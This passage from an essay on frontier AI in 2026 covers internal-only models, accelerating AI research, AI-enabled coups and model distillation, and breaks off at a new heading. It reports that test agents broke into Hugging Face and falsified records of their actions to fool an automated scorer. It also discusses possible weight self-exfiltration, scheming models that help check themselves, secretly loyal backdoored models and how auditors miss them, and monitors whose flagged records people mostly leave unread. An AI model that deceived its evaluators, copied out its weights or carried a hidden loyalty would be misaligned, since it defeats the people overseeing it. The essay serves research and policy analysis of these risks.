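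The agents' deception had a similarly limited aim. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified the record of some of their actions. The cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. The researchers could therefore read a fairly candid account of what the agents were doing, which a model that regarded the researchers as opponents might not have given them.

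The incident also does not show that these models want independence. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack told Fortune that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, argues that the public evidence does not rule out that agents left copies of themselves running inside OpenAI or took their own weights, though he doubts that they did. They would have had their best opportunity once they controlled the research cluster on 19 July, six days after the end of the period that OpenAI allowed the outside investigators to examine.

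## Models used only by their makers, and faster AI research

Mills reports that by November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at both companies, Mills writes. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. In internal tests, the newest models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain. One researcher said models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many current safety methods would then stop working.

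Staff disagreed about what to do. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A milder version would let outsiders buy products built on those models for business, science or mathematics, but keep the general model inside the company. Others wanted to stop training new models. Only a halt to training would keep a company from having a model it cannot control, because the other proposals only limit who else can use it.

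OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's reply went further, covering its own use of its models as well as what it sells. The company said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Some employees doubted that executives would put safety before profit. Mills's sources are anonymous, but Anthropic's alignment lead had written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

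### What holding a model back prevents

If outsiders cannot use a model, they cannot use it to attack a hospital's computers or plan a biological weapon. This is a large benefit when the model has dangerous skills, because a public service may have hundreds of millions of users and a few of them will be malicious. Delaying release also gives the company time to test the model and build safeguards, as Anthropic did between Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5 in June. The company can still release the model later.

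These benefits depend on what the company does in the meantime. Glasswing's partners could repair their software because Anthropic had told them about Mythos Preview and given them access. A company that keeps a model secret gives defenders no warning. Extra time for testing also helps less if staff already use the model for everyday work, because that work could cause harm before the test results arrive. Testing has its own risks, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

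### Risks that begin before release

In January 2025, before the models in dispute existed, METR argued that withholding a model does not make it safe. METR is the non-profit that later investigated the Hugging Face attack. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares AI testing with crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices. Those tests take place before a product goes on sale because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI can endanger people who have never used it, even while its developer is still training it.

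METR identified three such dangers: thieves might steal the weights, employees might misuse the model, and the model might pursue goals nobody gave it. A misaligned model could sabotage research, copy its weights to outside machines, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. This was mostly a forecast in 2025, but the Hugging Face break-in, carried out mainly by an internal-only model, has since confirmed part of it.

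A company can end the risk of customer misuse by closing its public service, and the risks of internal use by telling staff to stop using the model. But the weights can be stolen as long as they exist, so even a model that nobody uses needs strong security. Training a model therefore creates a risk even if the company considers it too dangerous to run.

Secrecy adds to these risks because people cannot prepare for abilities they do not know about. METR gives the example of image generators without safeguards. People who do not know that such a tool can produce a convincing photograph of any scene have less reason to be suspicious of photographs, so anyone with access to the tool can mislead them more easily. METR concedes that secrecy also offers some protection, since thieves are less likely to target a model they have never heard of. It therefore asked companies to disclose dangerous abilities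 and their plans for handling them, without necessarily publishing every detail.

METR wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous ones before most of their staff began using it. It also wanted them to keep testing before release, which it agreed could prevent cybercrime by customers and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction.

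### An AI that helps build its successor

Three months later, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, added a danger that gets worse the longer a company keeps its best models to itself. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. The most valuable internal use would be AI research, because skilled researchers are the scarcest and most expensive workers a company has. That leads to a loop:

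1. A company trains a model that can do part of its researchers' work, such as writing training software or preparing data.
2. The company sets many copies of the model to work on the next one, and so finds improvements sooner.
3. The next model is better at research and takes over more of the work, which brings the following model sooner still.
4. The company gets further ahead of its competitors. Selling its best model would help them catch up, so it releases less.
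5. Outsiders see only the older models and underestimate how fast the company is moving.

The loop is especially dangerous if one of the models is scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company would give such a model computing power and access to company systems so that it could do research. If the model had also replaced some of the safety researchers, it would help check itself and its successors. Stix and colleagues also feared that a few people could use the loop to gain great power before anyone outside the company noticed.

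The loop can also stall. If AI made half of a research project instantaneous and the other half took as long as before, the project would go only twice as fast. Experiments take computing power no matter how quickly a model thinks of them, and improvements may get harder to find. When Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025, there was hardly any public evidence about how companies used their internal models, so only people with access to a company's private data could tell whether the loop had started.

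### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got some of that access in 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis.

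METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with clear right answers, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the index that Epoch AI uses to measure the capability lag. Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

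The estimate depends on the method, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the scores. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Models also already get most of the answers right on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure.

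Outsiders could not have seen this acceleration clearly from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that those models are also consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. The scores of unreleased models rule out that explanation. This is good evidence that keeping models internal can hide a change in the speed of progress as well as the abilities of a particular model.

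METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Code output is a poor measure of research, since a model can write a lot of code that adds little. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers had seen "signs of life". People were still directing the research, so AI development was only partly automated.

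METR's staff had not expected such a large effect. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its finding.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, estimated how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra starts from the two main sources of progress, more computing power for training and better algorithms.

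Suppose computing power and algorithms each contributed half of past progress. If computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate of progress, because 0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2. If algorithms contributed two-thirds of past progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so if computing power stays the same, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. The easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten times as much. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

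Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, and its agreement with the staff's guesses may be a coincidence. But if AI is already multiplying the researchers' labour by ten, a somewhat better model could multiply it by more, so the loop might continue. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

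### The evidence Anthropic removed

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR says it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for a future model and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information was removed because it could speed up other AI developers.

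That reason is plausible, and it makes the problem harder to solve. The best evidence that a company has found a faster way to do research is often a description of the method, and publishing it would help competitors do the same. A company could therefore have an honest reason to withhold facts the public needs.

Lorica notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did this partway through the review, before METR had reached a conclusion on the subject, so outsiders lost a useful test of the company's priorities.

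One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Its access was already widening before the assessment ended. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes an arrangement, announced on 15 October, that gives six METR employees workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

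### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company came to say it had met the threshold. Under the policy, progress has doubled if one year brings what would have taken two without much help from AI. AI must also plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic can meet the threshold by observing such a doubling or by expecting one. It would also meet the threshold if a model could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to doing this.

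Anthropic made the announcement in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. In October it warned investors that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall pace and its expectations for later models, not on observations of the models it already had.

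It may have met the threshold earlier. In August Anthropic had reported a less than twofold acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Cotra concluded from METR's November findings that it had.

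Letting a forecast count makes sense because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has doubled, the research behind those scores is finished and its results may already be speeding up the next round. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company doesn't say in its filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop, either. Its policy calls for recording all critical AI development, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, testing alignment more thoroughly, and doing ambitious security research. The policy makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. According to the filing, as Claude does more of the work, parts of the company may become hard "for any individual or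 group of humans to understand and control".

### A waiting period between models

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will not use a model that advances the frontier for research that makes future models more capable until 14 days after training it. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that Amodei wants a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies, and that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

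The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a two-week wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that a company needs six more generations of models to reach the most dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months.

The actual delay would probably be shorter in both cases, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. The rule may be more useful for testing, since it gives staff two weeks to examine a new model before researchers use it to develop the next one. This is close to what METR asked for in 2025. But only Anthropic can check whether it is following the rule, and it alone decides which models count as advancing the frontier.

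### Whether companies would keep research models to themselves

Before the debate at Anthropic and OpenAI became public, some AI researchers already expected companies to withhold such models. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. They asked whether companies would publicly release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep them internal and four expected a public release. The other six said it would depend on the company or the government, or that companies might sell weaker versions.

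Participants most often expected secrecy because of competition, which came up in 12 interviews. Ten mentioned the shortage of computing power, since a chip that serves customers cannot run research at the same time. One estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. At that rate, selling access to a model would make more sense than using it internally only if customers were very profitable.

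Ten participants also mentioned a strong reason to release models: AI companies need revenue and new investment to pay for the next one. A start-up founder said people overestimate the chance of secrecy because "holding a model back is expensive". Seven thought governments might stop companies from keeping such models to themselves, and one predicted an FBI raid. The US government did intervene in June 2026, but it restricted access to Fable 5 instead.

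The sample is small and not representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many because they had written about the subject and others through personal recommendations. They used Claude to help sort the answers into categories. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the exact split.

Those reasons favour releasing some models and keeping others internal, and by late 2026 companies were doing something close to that. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November but kept stronger models internal. A participant had described a likely version of this, in which a company never releases its largest model but uses it to train cheaper ones for sale. Customers would have a good product but little idea how far it was behind the largest model.

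### How a seven-month gap could widen

If a company's progress speeds up, measuring its lead in months understates how far ahead it is. Suppose outsiders are always seven months behind, counting the time the company uses each model privately. If the company starts making progress twice as fast and the delay stays the same, its seven-month lead will represent as much progress as 14 months did before.

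The gap doubles gradually, because outsiders spend the first seven months catching up with work the company did at the old pace. If outsiders cannot move faster than the old pace, the gap keeps growing after those seven months. The table gives the gap in months of progress at the old pace.

| Months since the company doubled its pace | Outsiders stay seven months behind | Outsiders continue at the old pace |
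|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 14 | 14 |
| 12 | 14 | 19 |

The seven-month delay is an assumption, and the doubling is METR's central estimate for one company. METR considered speed-ups from 1.3 to 3 plausible, and across that range the same seven-month delay would equal 9 to 21 months of progress at the old pace. Benchmark progress may also translate poorly into real advantages. But a lead equal to 14 months of progress at the old pace could matter a great deal in a field such as hacking, where defenders need time to prepare for each new ability.

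Diffusion, the spread of abilities from one developer to others, could shrink the gap again. If it cut the delay from seven months to three and a half, the gap would return to seven months of progress at the old pace. If outsiders only doubled their own pace, for example by using hosted models for their research, the gap would stop growing but would not shrink. Employees change jobs and talk, and some interviewees thought a culture of boasting would make secrets hard to keep. According to AISI, the estimated lag for cyberattacks shrank between 2025 and mid-2026.

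Much of that diffusion depended on companies releasing their models, because competitors can study a product, train on its answers and use it to write their own software. They can't do any of this with a model that only its developer's staff can use. A company that stops releasing its best models therefore prevents customers from misusing them, but also slows the diffusion that would otherwise limit its lead.

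Publishing the weights would speed up diffusion but would not put everyone on equal terms. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, quoted by Mowshowitz, says AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users have. A university with a copy of the same model could not set nearly as many agents to work on its successor. The main beneficiaries would be other companies with large datacenters, which could start the same loop themselves. This would reduce the first company's lead and give several companies a reason to hurry.

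## How a few insiders could use a confined AI to take power

In a company with such a lead, a few executives would decide what the best model worked on, and they might use it to take power for themselves. Two of OpenAI's founders raised this danger in 2017, when they objected to a structure that could have made Musk a dictator. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains in detail how insiders might do this. Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of very advanced AI, published the report. It defines a coup as an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group or one person.

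No one is known to have attempted such a coup. The case for taking the danger seriously rests on reasoning about what future AI would make possible, comparisons with past coups, and a few laboratory experiments.

### Replacing the people a coup needs

Taking over a country has always required many people to cooperate. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson describes two kinds of coup. In a military coup, part of the armed forces overthrows the government. In an executive coup, a sitting leader strips other institutions of the power to stop them. Either can fail if enough people refuse to take part. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Staff barricaded the doors, many soldiers held back, and legislators voted the order down within hours.

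AI workers could make this cooperation unnecessary. If machines did the work of soldiers, police and civil servants, a plotter would need only the machines to obey. A human soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd, and a clerk may call a journalist. But thousands of copies of one model would respond to an order in much the same way, so a plotter who could count on one copy could probably count on all of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that existing dictatorships need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be.

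The argument assumes AI that can do nearly all of this work, including physical work done by robots. The models of 2026 cannot run an army or a ministry. They have gone furthest in replacing people inside the companies that build them.

### Machines that obey the person in charge

Davidson and colleagues name three ways AI could make a coup easier. One is that leaders could replace their staff with AIs loyal only to them. They could do this without deceiving anyone. For example, a president could order a security agency to use AI that follows the president's instructions, and the agency could write that requirement into the contract. Human officials owe a duty to the law as well as to their superiors, and a court can punish them for carrying out an illegal order, but an AI will refuse such an order only if somebody has trained it to.

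A leader could also take power with an open-weight model, perhaps more easily than with a confined one. A government with its own datacenter could download the model, remove its refusals and train it to obey a single office. It would need the company's help to do the same with a hosted model, and the company might refuse, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. A developer that has published its weights has no practical way to refuse. But the hosting company's veto protects the public only from people outside the company, since nobody has a similar veto over its own executives.

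### Loyalties hidden in a model

The people who train a model could also make it secretly loyal to them. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines such a model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that trained the model.

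Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts hidden loyalties by how narrow their trigger is and how much the model decides for itself. In the simplest kind, a code phrase makes the model take one fixed action. In the most flexible kind, the model continually judges whether it has a chance to help its master and chooses how. A coup would probably need something close to the most flexible kind, because a plotter could not foresee every situation years ahead.

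Experiments so far have dealt with narrower loyalties. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes work by Lamerton and Roger, who trained open-weight Qwen-2.5 models to favour a chosen party under specific conditions. Auditors who could question the models but not look inside them failed to tell them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what sort of loyalty to look for. This matters because a hosted model's customers can test it only by questioning it. But the experiment does not show that anyone could build and hide a loyalty flexible enough to guide a coup.

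The nearest case outside a laboratory is Grok, made by Musk's company xAI. In 2025 it looked up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintentional and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Users noticed because Grok displayed its searches. A loyalty designed to stay hidden would presumably not leave such an obvious trace.

A model could have hidden loyalties whether it is confined or released openly. A developer could publish a secretly loyal model, and anyone could add a loyalty of their own to an open model and share the altered copy. But confinement makes hidden loyalties harder to find, because outsiders cannot examine the weights, and the company hosting the model could serve one version to auditors and another to a ministry. If the model is used only inside the company, the only people who can inspect it are colleagues of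 whoever might have tampered with it.

### Exclusive access to the best model

The report's other risk factor is exclusive access to abilities that would help someone gain power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. A small group could use these abilities for months to collect money, allies and secrets before it did anything that looked like a coup.

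The group taking power could be much smaller than the company. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. An executive who could quietly redirect a tenth of them would have about 3,000 workers without recruiting anyone. Most staff might not know, especially if the executive used a version of the model that didn't refuse requests and could decide who saw the logs.

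Exclusive access, unlike the other two risk factors, depends on confinement. A developer that publishes its newest model immediately gives up its monopoly on that model, though it may keep most of the computing power. Publishing an older model helps much less, because the plotters would use the newer one.

How useful an exclusive model would be depends on how far ahead of its competitors it is. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the extreme case, in which AI-driven progress is so fast that the first project to build a general AI becomes, in effect, a world government. It also describes a less dramatic alternative, in which progress hits bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. METR measured a doubling of Anthropic's pace, which makes the less dramatic outcome somewhat less likely but falls far short of the extreme case.

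### From automated research to a coup

In one of the report's scenarios, the head of an AI company takes over a country using military robots that the country bought. The table lists the steps and the people who would have a chance to interrupt them.

| Step | Who could interrupt it | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents take over most of the company's research | The board, or a regulator that insists on people in key posts | Rivals are automating too, and the company would lose its lead |
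| The chief executive has agents train a hidden loyalty into the next model | Staff who read the training data or the agents' logs | Few people read them, and the agents may write the logs |
| That model helps build its successors and passes the loyalty on | Outside auditors | Questioning the model does not reveal the loyalty |
| The armed forces buy robots that run on a later model | Military testers, rival suppliers, or legislators who control the budget | The robots behave well in tests, and other countries are buying theirs |
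| The robots seize the government | Other troops, or machines from another supplier | They may be too slow, too few or unsure whom to obey |

The plotter could take power by controlling only part of the army. Davidson and colleagues point out that some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because other forces did not step in.

By late 2026 companies were well into the first step. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still set the broad direction, and senior staff approved the most important decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, so a plotter would still have had to deceive or recruit some of them. These people are probably the best protection at present, but companies have a growing incentive to automate their jobs because each remaining human decision delays the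 rest of the work.

People already check little of what AI agents do. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about misaligned agents, but the lack of human review would also help an executive plotting to take power. The executive might also be able to change what the monitors look for.

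Courts would have little role in the early steps unless an employee came forward with evidence. They also depend on someone suing in time, and Musk sued too late over OpenAI's founding promises. Once armed machines are in the streets, a ruling helps only if someone with force of their own obeys it. The better chances to stop the plot come before the military purchase, when the plotter has a tampered model but no army.

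AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a less violent route, in which a chief executive uses secretly loyal AI to gain influence over government and civil society. The project calls this outcome "all-too-plausible", but assumes that the executive is hungry for power and will act when the chance comes, and leaves readers to judge how likely that is.

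A commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* thought a chief executive would be very unlikely to become dictator without secretly loyal AI. The commenter doubted that subtle manipulation by such an AI, for instance through social media algorithms, would change that, and guessed that it would multiply the odds by ten at most, for example from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The commenter admitted to knowing little about how easily such methods shift political power, and nobody else has good data on that either.

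Plotters would also run a serious risk. As a comment on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out, people who seize power with AI must trust it to act for them, because they can't easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI is misaligned, it might keep the power for itself. This might deter a careful plotter, but a careless one might go ahead, and the attempt could end with people losing control of the AI.

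### Amodei's warning about companies like his own

Executives of AI companies have acknowledged some of this danger. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei as uncomfortable with how much power was concentrating in his industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident". In his essay the month before, he ranked the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize or extend power, in this order: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with strong AI industries, undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and AI companies.

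Amodei includes AI companies among those who might use AI to take power, though he calls it "somewhat awkward" to say this as the head of one. He names them because they control the datacenters, train the models and know best how to use them. Some also reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day through their products, which they could use to indoctrinate those users. Companies mainly lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Building the tools of a dictatorship, such as an army of drones, would be illegal for a company or would at least look very suspicious.

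This is a good reason to rank companies below states, but it is weaker in the robot scenario, where the state builds the army and the company supplies only the model. Amodei's ranking also suits Anthropic, which sells AI to American defence and intelligence agencies and regards a Chinese lead as the greater danger. But he also thinks ordinary corporate governance, which protects shareholders and prevents fraud, is probably inadequate for AI companies.

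### Whether one Western project would be safer

A government worried about several private companies might merge them into one project under its own supervision. This would be the strictest form of confinement, with one organisation holding the only set of leading Western models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that in 2024 a US commission on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Experts disagree about how likely centralisation is.

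Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several. A single project would have no Western competitor to race, so it could spend longer on safety. Pooling everyone's chips might also extend the lead over China and leave more time to pause. But China might pool its own chips in response, and a government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would find it hard to defend a pause. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies examine one another's models and publish safety research to look responsible.

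A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help with security. If five companies each had a 5% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 23%. A single project would be safer unless its own risk exceeded 23%, which could happen because it would attract more determined attackers and might employ more people than any of the five. Forethought thinks a merger would probably keep weights from weaker thieves, but is less sure it would stop China.

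It is clearer that a single project would make it easier for a few insiders to take power. No competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose a hidden loyalty in its AI. Without a rival that might sell a model first, the project would also lose its main commercial reason to sell its best one. And it would work so closely with the government that the two could no longer check each other. The government could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models but could later drop that requirement, whereas a company that faces competitors has to sell to survive.

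Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising AI development in one project would probably do more harm than good, because it concentrates power. It is much more confident that nobody should be sure centralisation would be good. The conclusion depends on how one weighs the risk of dictatorship against the risk of an AI escaping human control. Someone who thinks loss of control is by far the more likely disaster could accept Forethought's whole analysis and still prefer one project, because each additional developer might build a misaligned AI.

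### Rivals, governments and open weights as checks

In 2026 no single company had a monopoly on strong models, so an executive who tried to seize power with one would face competitors with models of similar strength. This competition protects against exclusive access. It protects less well against hidden loyalties, because the company in the robot scenario needs only the contract, not a large lead over its competitors. Competitors also have to find out about a plot before they can resist it, and they know little about one another's internal models.

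A balance between AI powers may not protect the people living under them either. Amodei imagines several states with powerful AI that cannot defeat one another but can all repress their own populations. A company's customers or the residents of a company town would be in a somewhat different position, since a company has no police force. Their position would be more similar if the company's leaders had taken over a government.

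The best reason to doubt that an executive could rule a country may be that states, unlike companies, have armies. Gruber (2026) quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who wrote that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company". The June order against Fable 5 was a milder step, but it showed how quickly the US government can act. In one ending of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, the government partly nationalises AI before any executive can take over.

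But a government can act only against a threat it has noticed, and hidden loyalties would turn its own machines against it. Intervention also moves control of the AI to a few officials, who may have ambitions of their own. *AI 2027* ends with a small oversight committee holding extreme power, an outcome it presents as undesirable. A president who wanted an executive coup might welcome a reason to take over the leading AI company.

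Open weights could in principle give everyone else the means to resist. Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI can counter tools such as drone armies, and that defenders need a comparable number of AI copies as well as comparable intelligence. Publishing weights gives outsiders the same intelligence after some delay, but few of them have the computing power to run as many copies as an AI company can.

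Even with only one rented server, a newspaper could use a model to search public contracts for signs of a plot, and a court could use one to check the AI company's evidence without the company's help. Other companies and allied governments have large datacenters and could use published weights at scale. A president planning an executive coup could do the same, without needing a host's permission. Open weights therefore help most when the danger comes from within an AI company and many other institutions have their own computing power.

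### Sharing access, auditing models and limiting insiders

Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the best models with several independent institutions, which does not require publishing the weights. A legislature, an audit office and rival companies could each have access to a model as strong as the one the developer's executives use. Glasswing did something like this for cyber defence, but the company that granted the access could end it. A plotter would probably cut off the legislature first. An independent host with its own copy of the weights would be harder to cut off, though each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

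They also want auditors to search models for hidden loyalties. Questioning a model is not enough, so auditors would need the weights, the training data and records of who changed what. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that auditors have one advantage because a loyalty has to favour somebody in particular. They could list the likely beneficiaries, starting with the company's own executives, and test whether the model treats them differently. Forethought wants researchers to build secretly loyal models to test which methods detect the loyalty and whether anyone can remove it.

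*AI Integrity* (2026), an American policy report, proposes government research programmes on detecting tampered models. It also proposes a centre where AI companies and security agencies would share information about threats. The centre would be more useful against foreign saboteurs than against a plot by the people who run one of those companies or agencies.

Rules on internal use would make it harder for an executive to use the company's agents for private ends. Stix and colleagues propose tiers of access to internal models, based on what each employee needs, with one internal body to decide on deployments and another to supervise daily use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies disclose roughly how many employees can use these models, how senior they are and which uses the company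 forbids. Companies could give regulators the details that would be risky to publish. Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda.

Promises like these are weak if only the company can check them. Outsiders can find problems the company has missed. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. The rules also have to bind executives. A model that refuses to help anyone seize power offers little protection if the chief executive can use a version without refusals. A company would need to require several people's approval to use such a version and keep logs that no executive can delete.

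Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. In the robot scenario, a second company's robots might then refuse to join the coup, or might even stop it. The suppliers' models would have to be independent too. If both companies had built on the same published weights, a loyalty hidden in those weights could be in both companies' robots.

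## Copying and theft of closed models

A plotter inside an AI company would need exclusive access to its model, and that exclusivity lasts only until somebody else has an equally good one. Someone can steal the weights, or a competitor can distil the model by training another one on its answers. Competitors can also develop an equally good model through their own research.

| Route | What the copier gets | What it costs | Whether the owner would know |
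|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The exact model, without the host's filters | Anything from a bribe to a long operation by a state, plus servers to run the model | Perhaps never, because the original stays in place |
| Distillation | Part of the ability, mainly in the areas the copier asked about | Fees for access, plus chips and a model to train | Often, because the requests pass through the host, but perhaps late |
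| Independent research | A comparable model and the knowledge to improve it | The full price of research and training | When the competitor announces its model |

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the best copy but learns little about how to build the next model. RAND, an American research organisation, points out that the know-how behind AI progress is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, which makes it far harder to contain than weights. So even a company that guarded its weights perfectly would eventually lose its monopoly on an ability.

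### How distillation works

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many tasks and trains its own model, the student, to predict the answers. If the stronger model writes out its reasoning, the student can learn the steps as well as the result. The stronger model can also write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

A closed model's answers can be bought cheaply. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells Chinese users access to Claude at 70% to 90% below the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they also sell records of their customers' requests and Claude's answers to AI developers. Suppose one request and its answer cost five cents at the official price. A hundred million of these exchanges would then cost $5 million officially and $0.5 million to $1.5 million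 on the grey market. Long programming tasks cost more than five cents, but even ten times these sums would be small next to the billions that frontier developers spend. Anyone copying a model this way still needs a capable model to train on the answers, and the chips to train it.

### Anthropic's accusations

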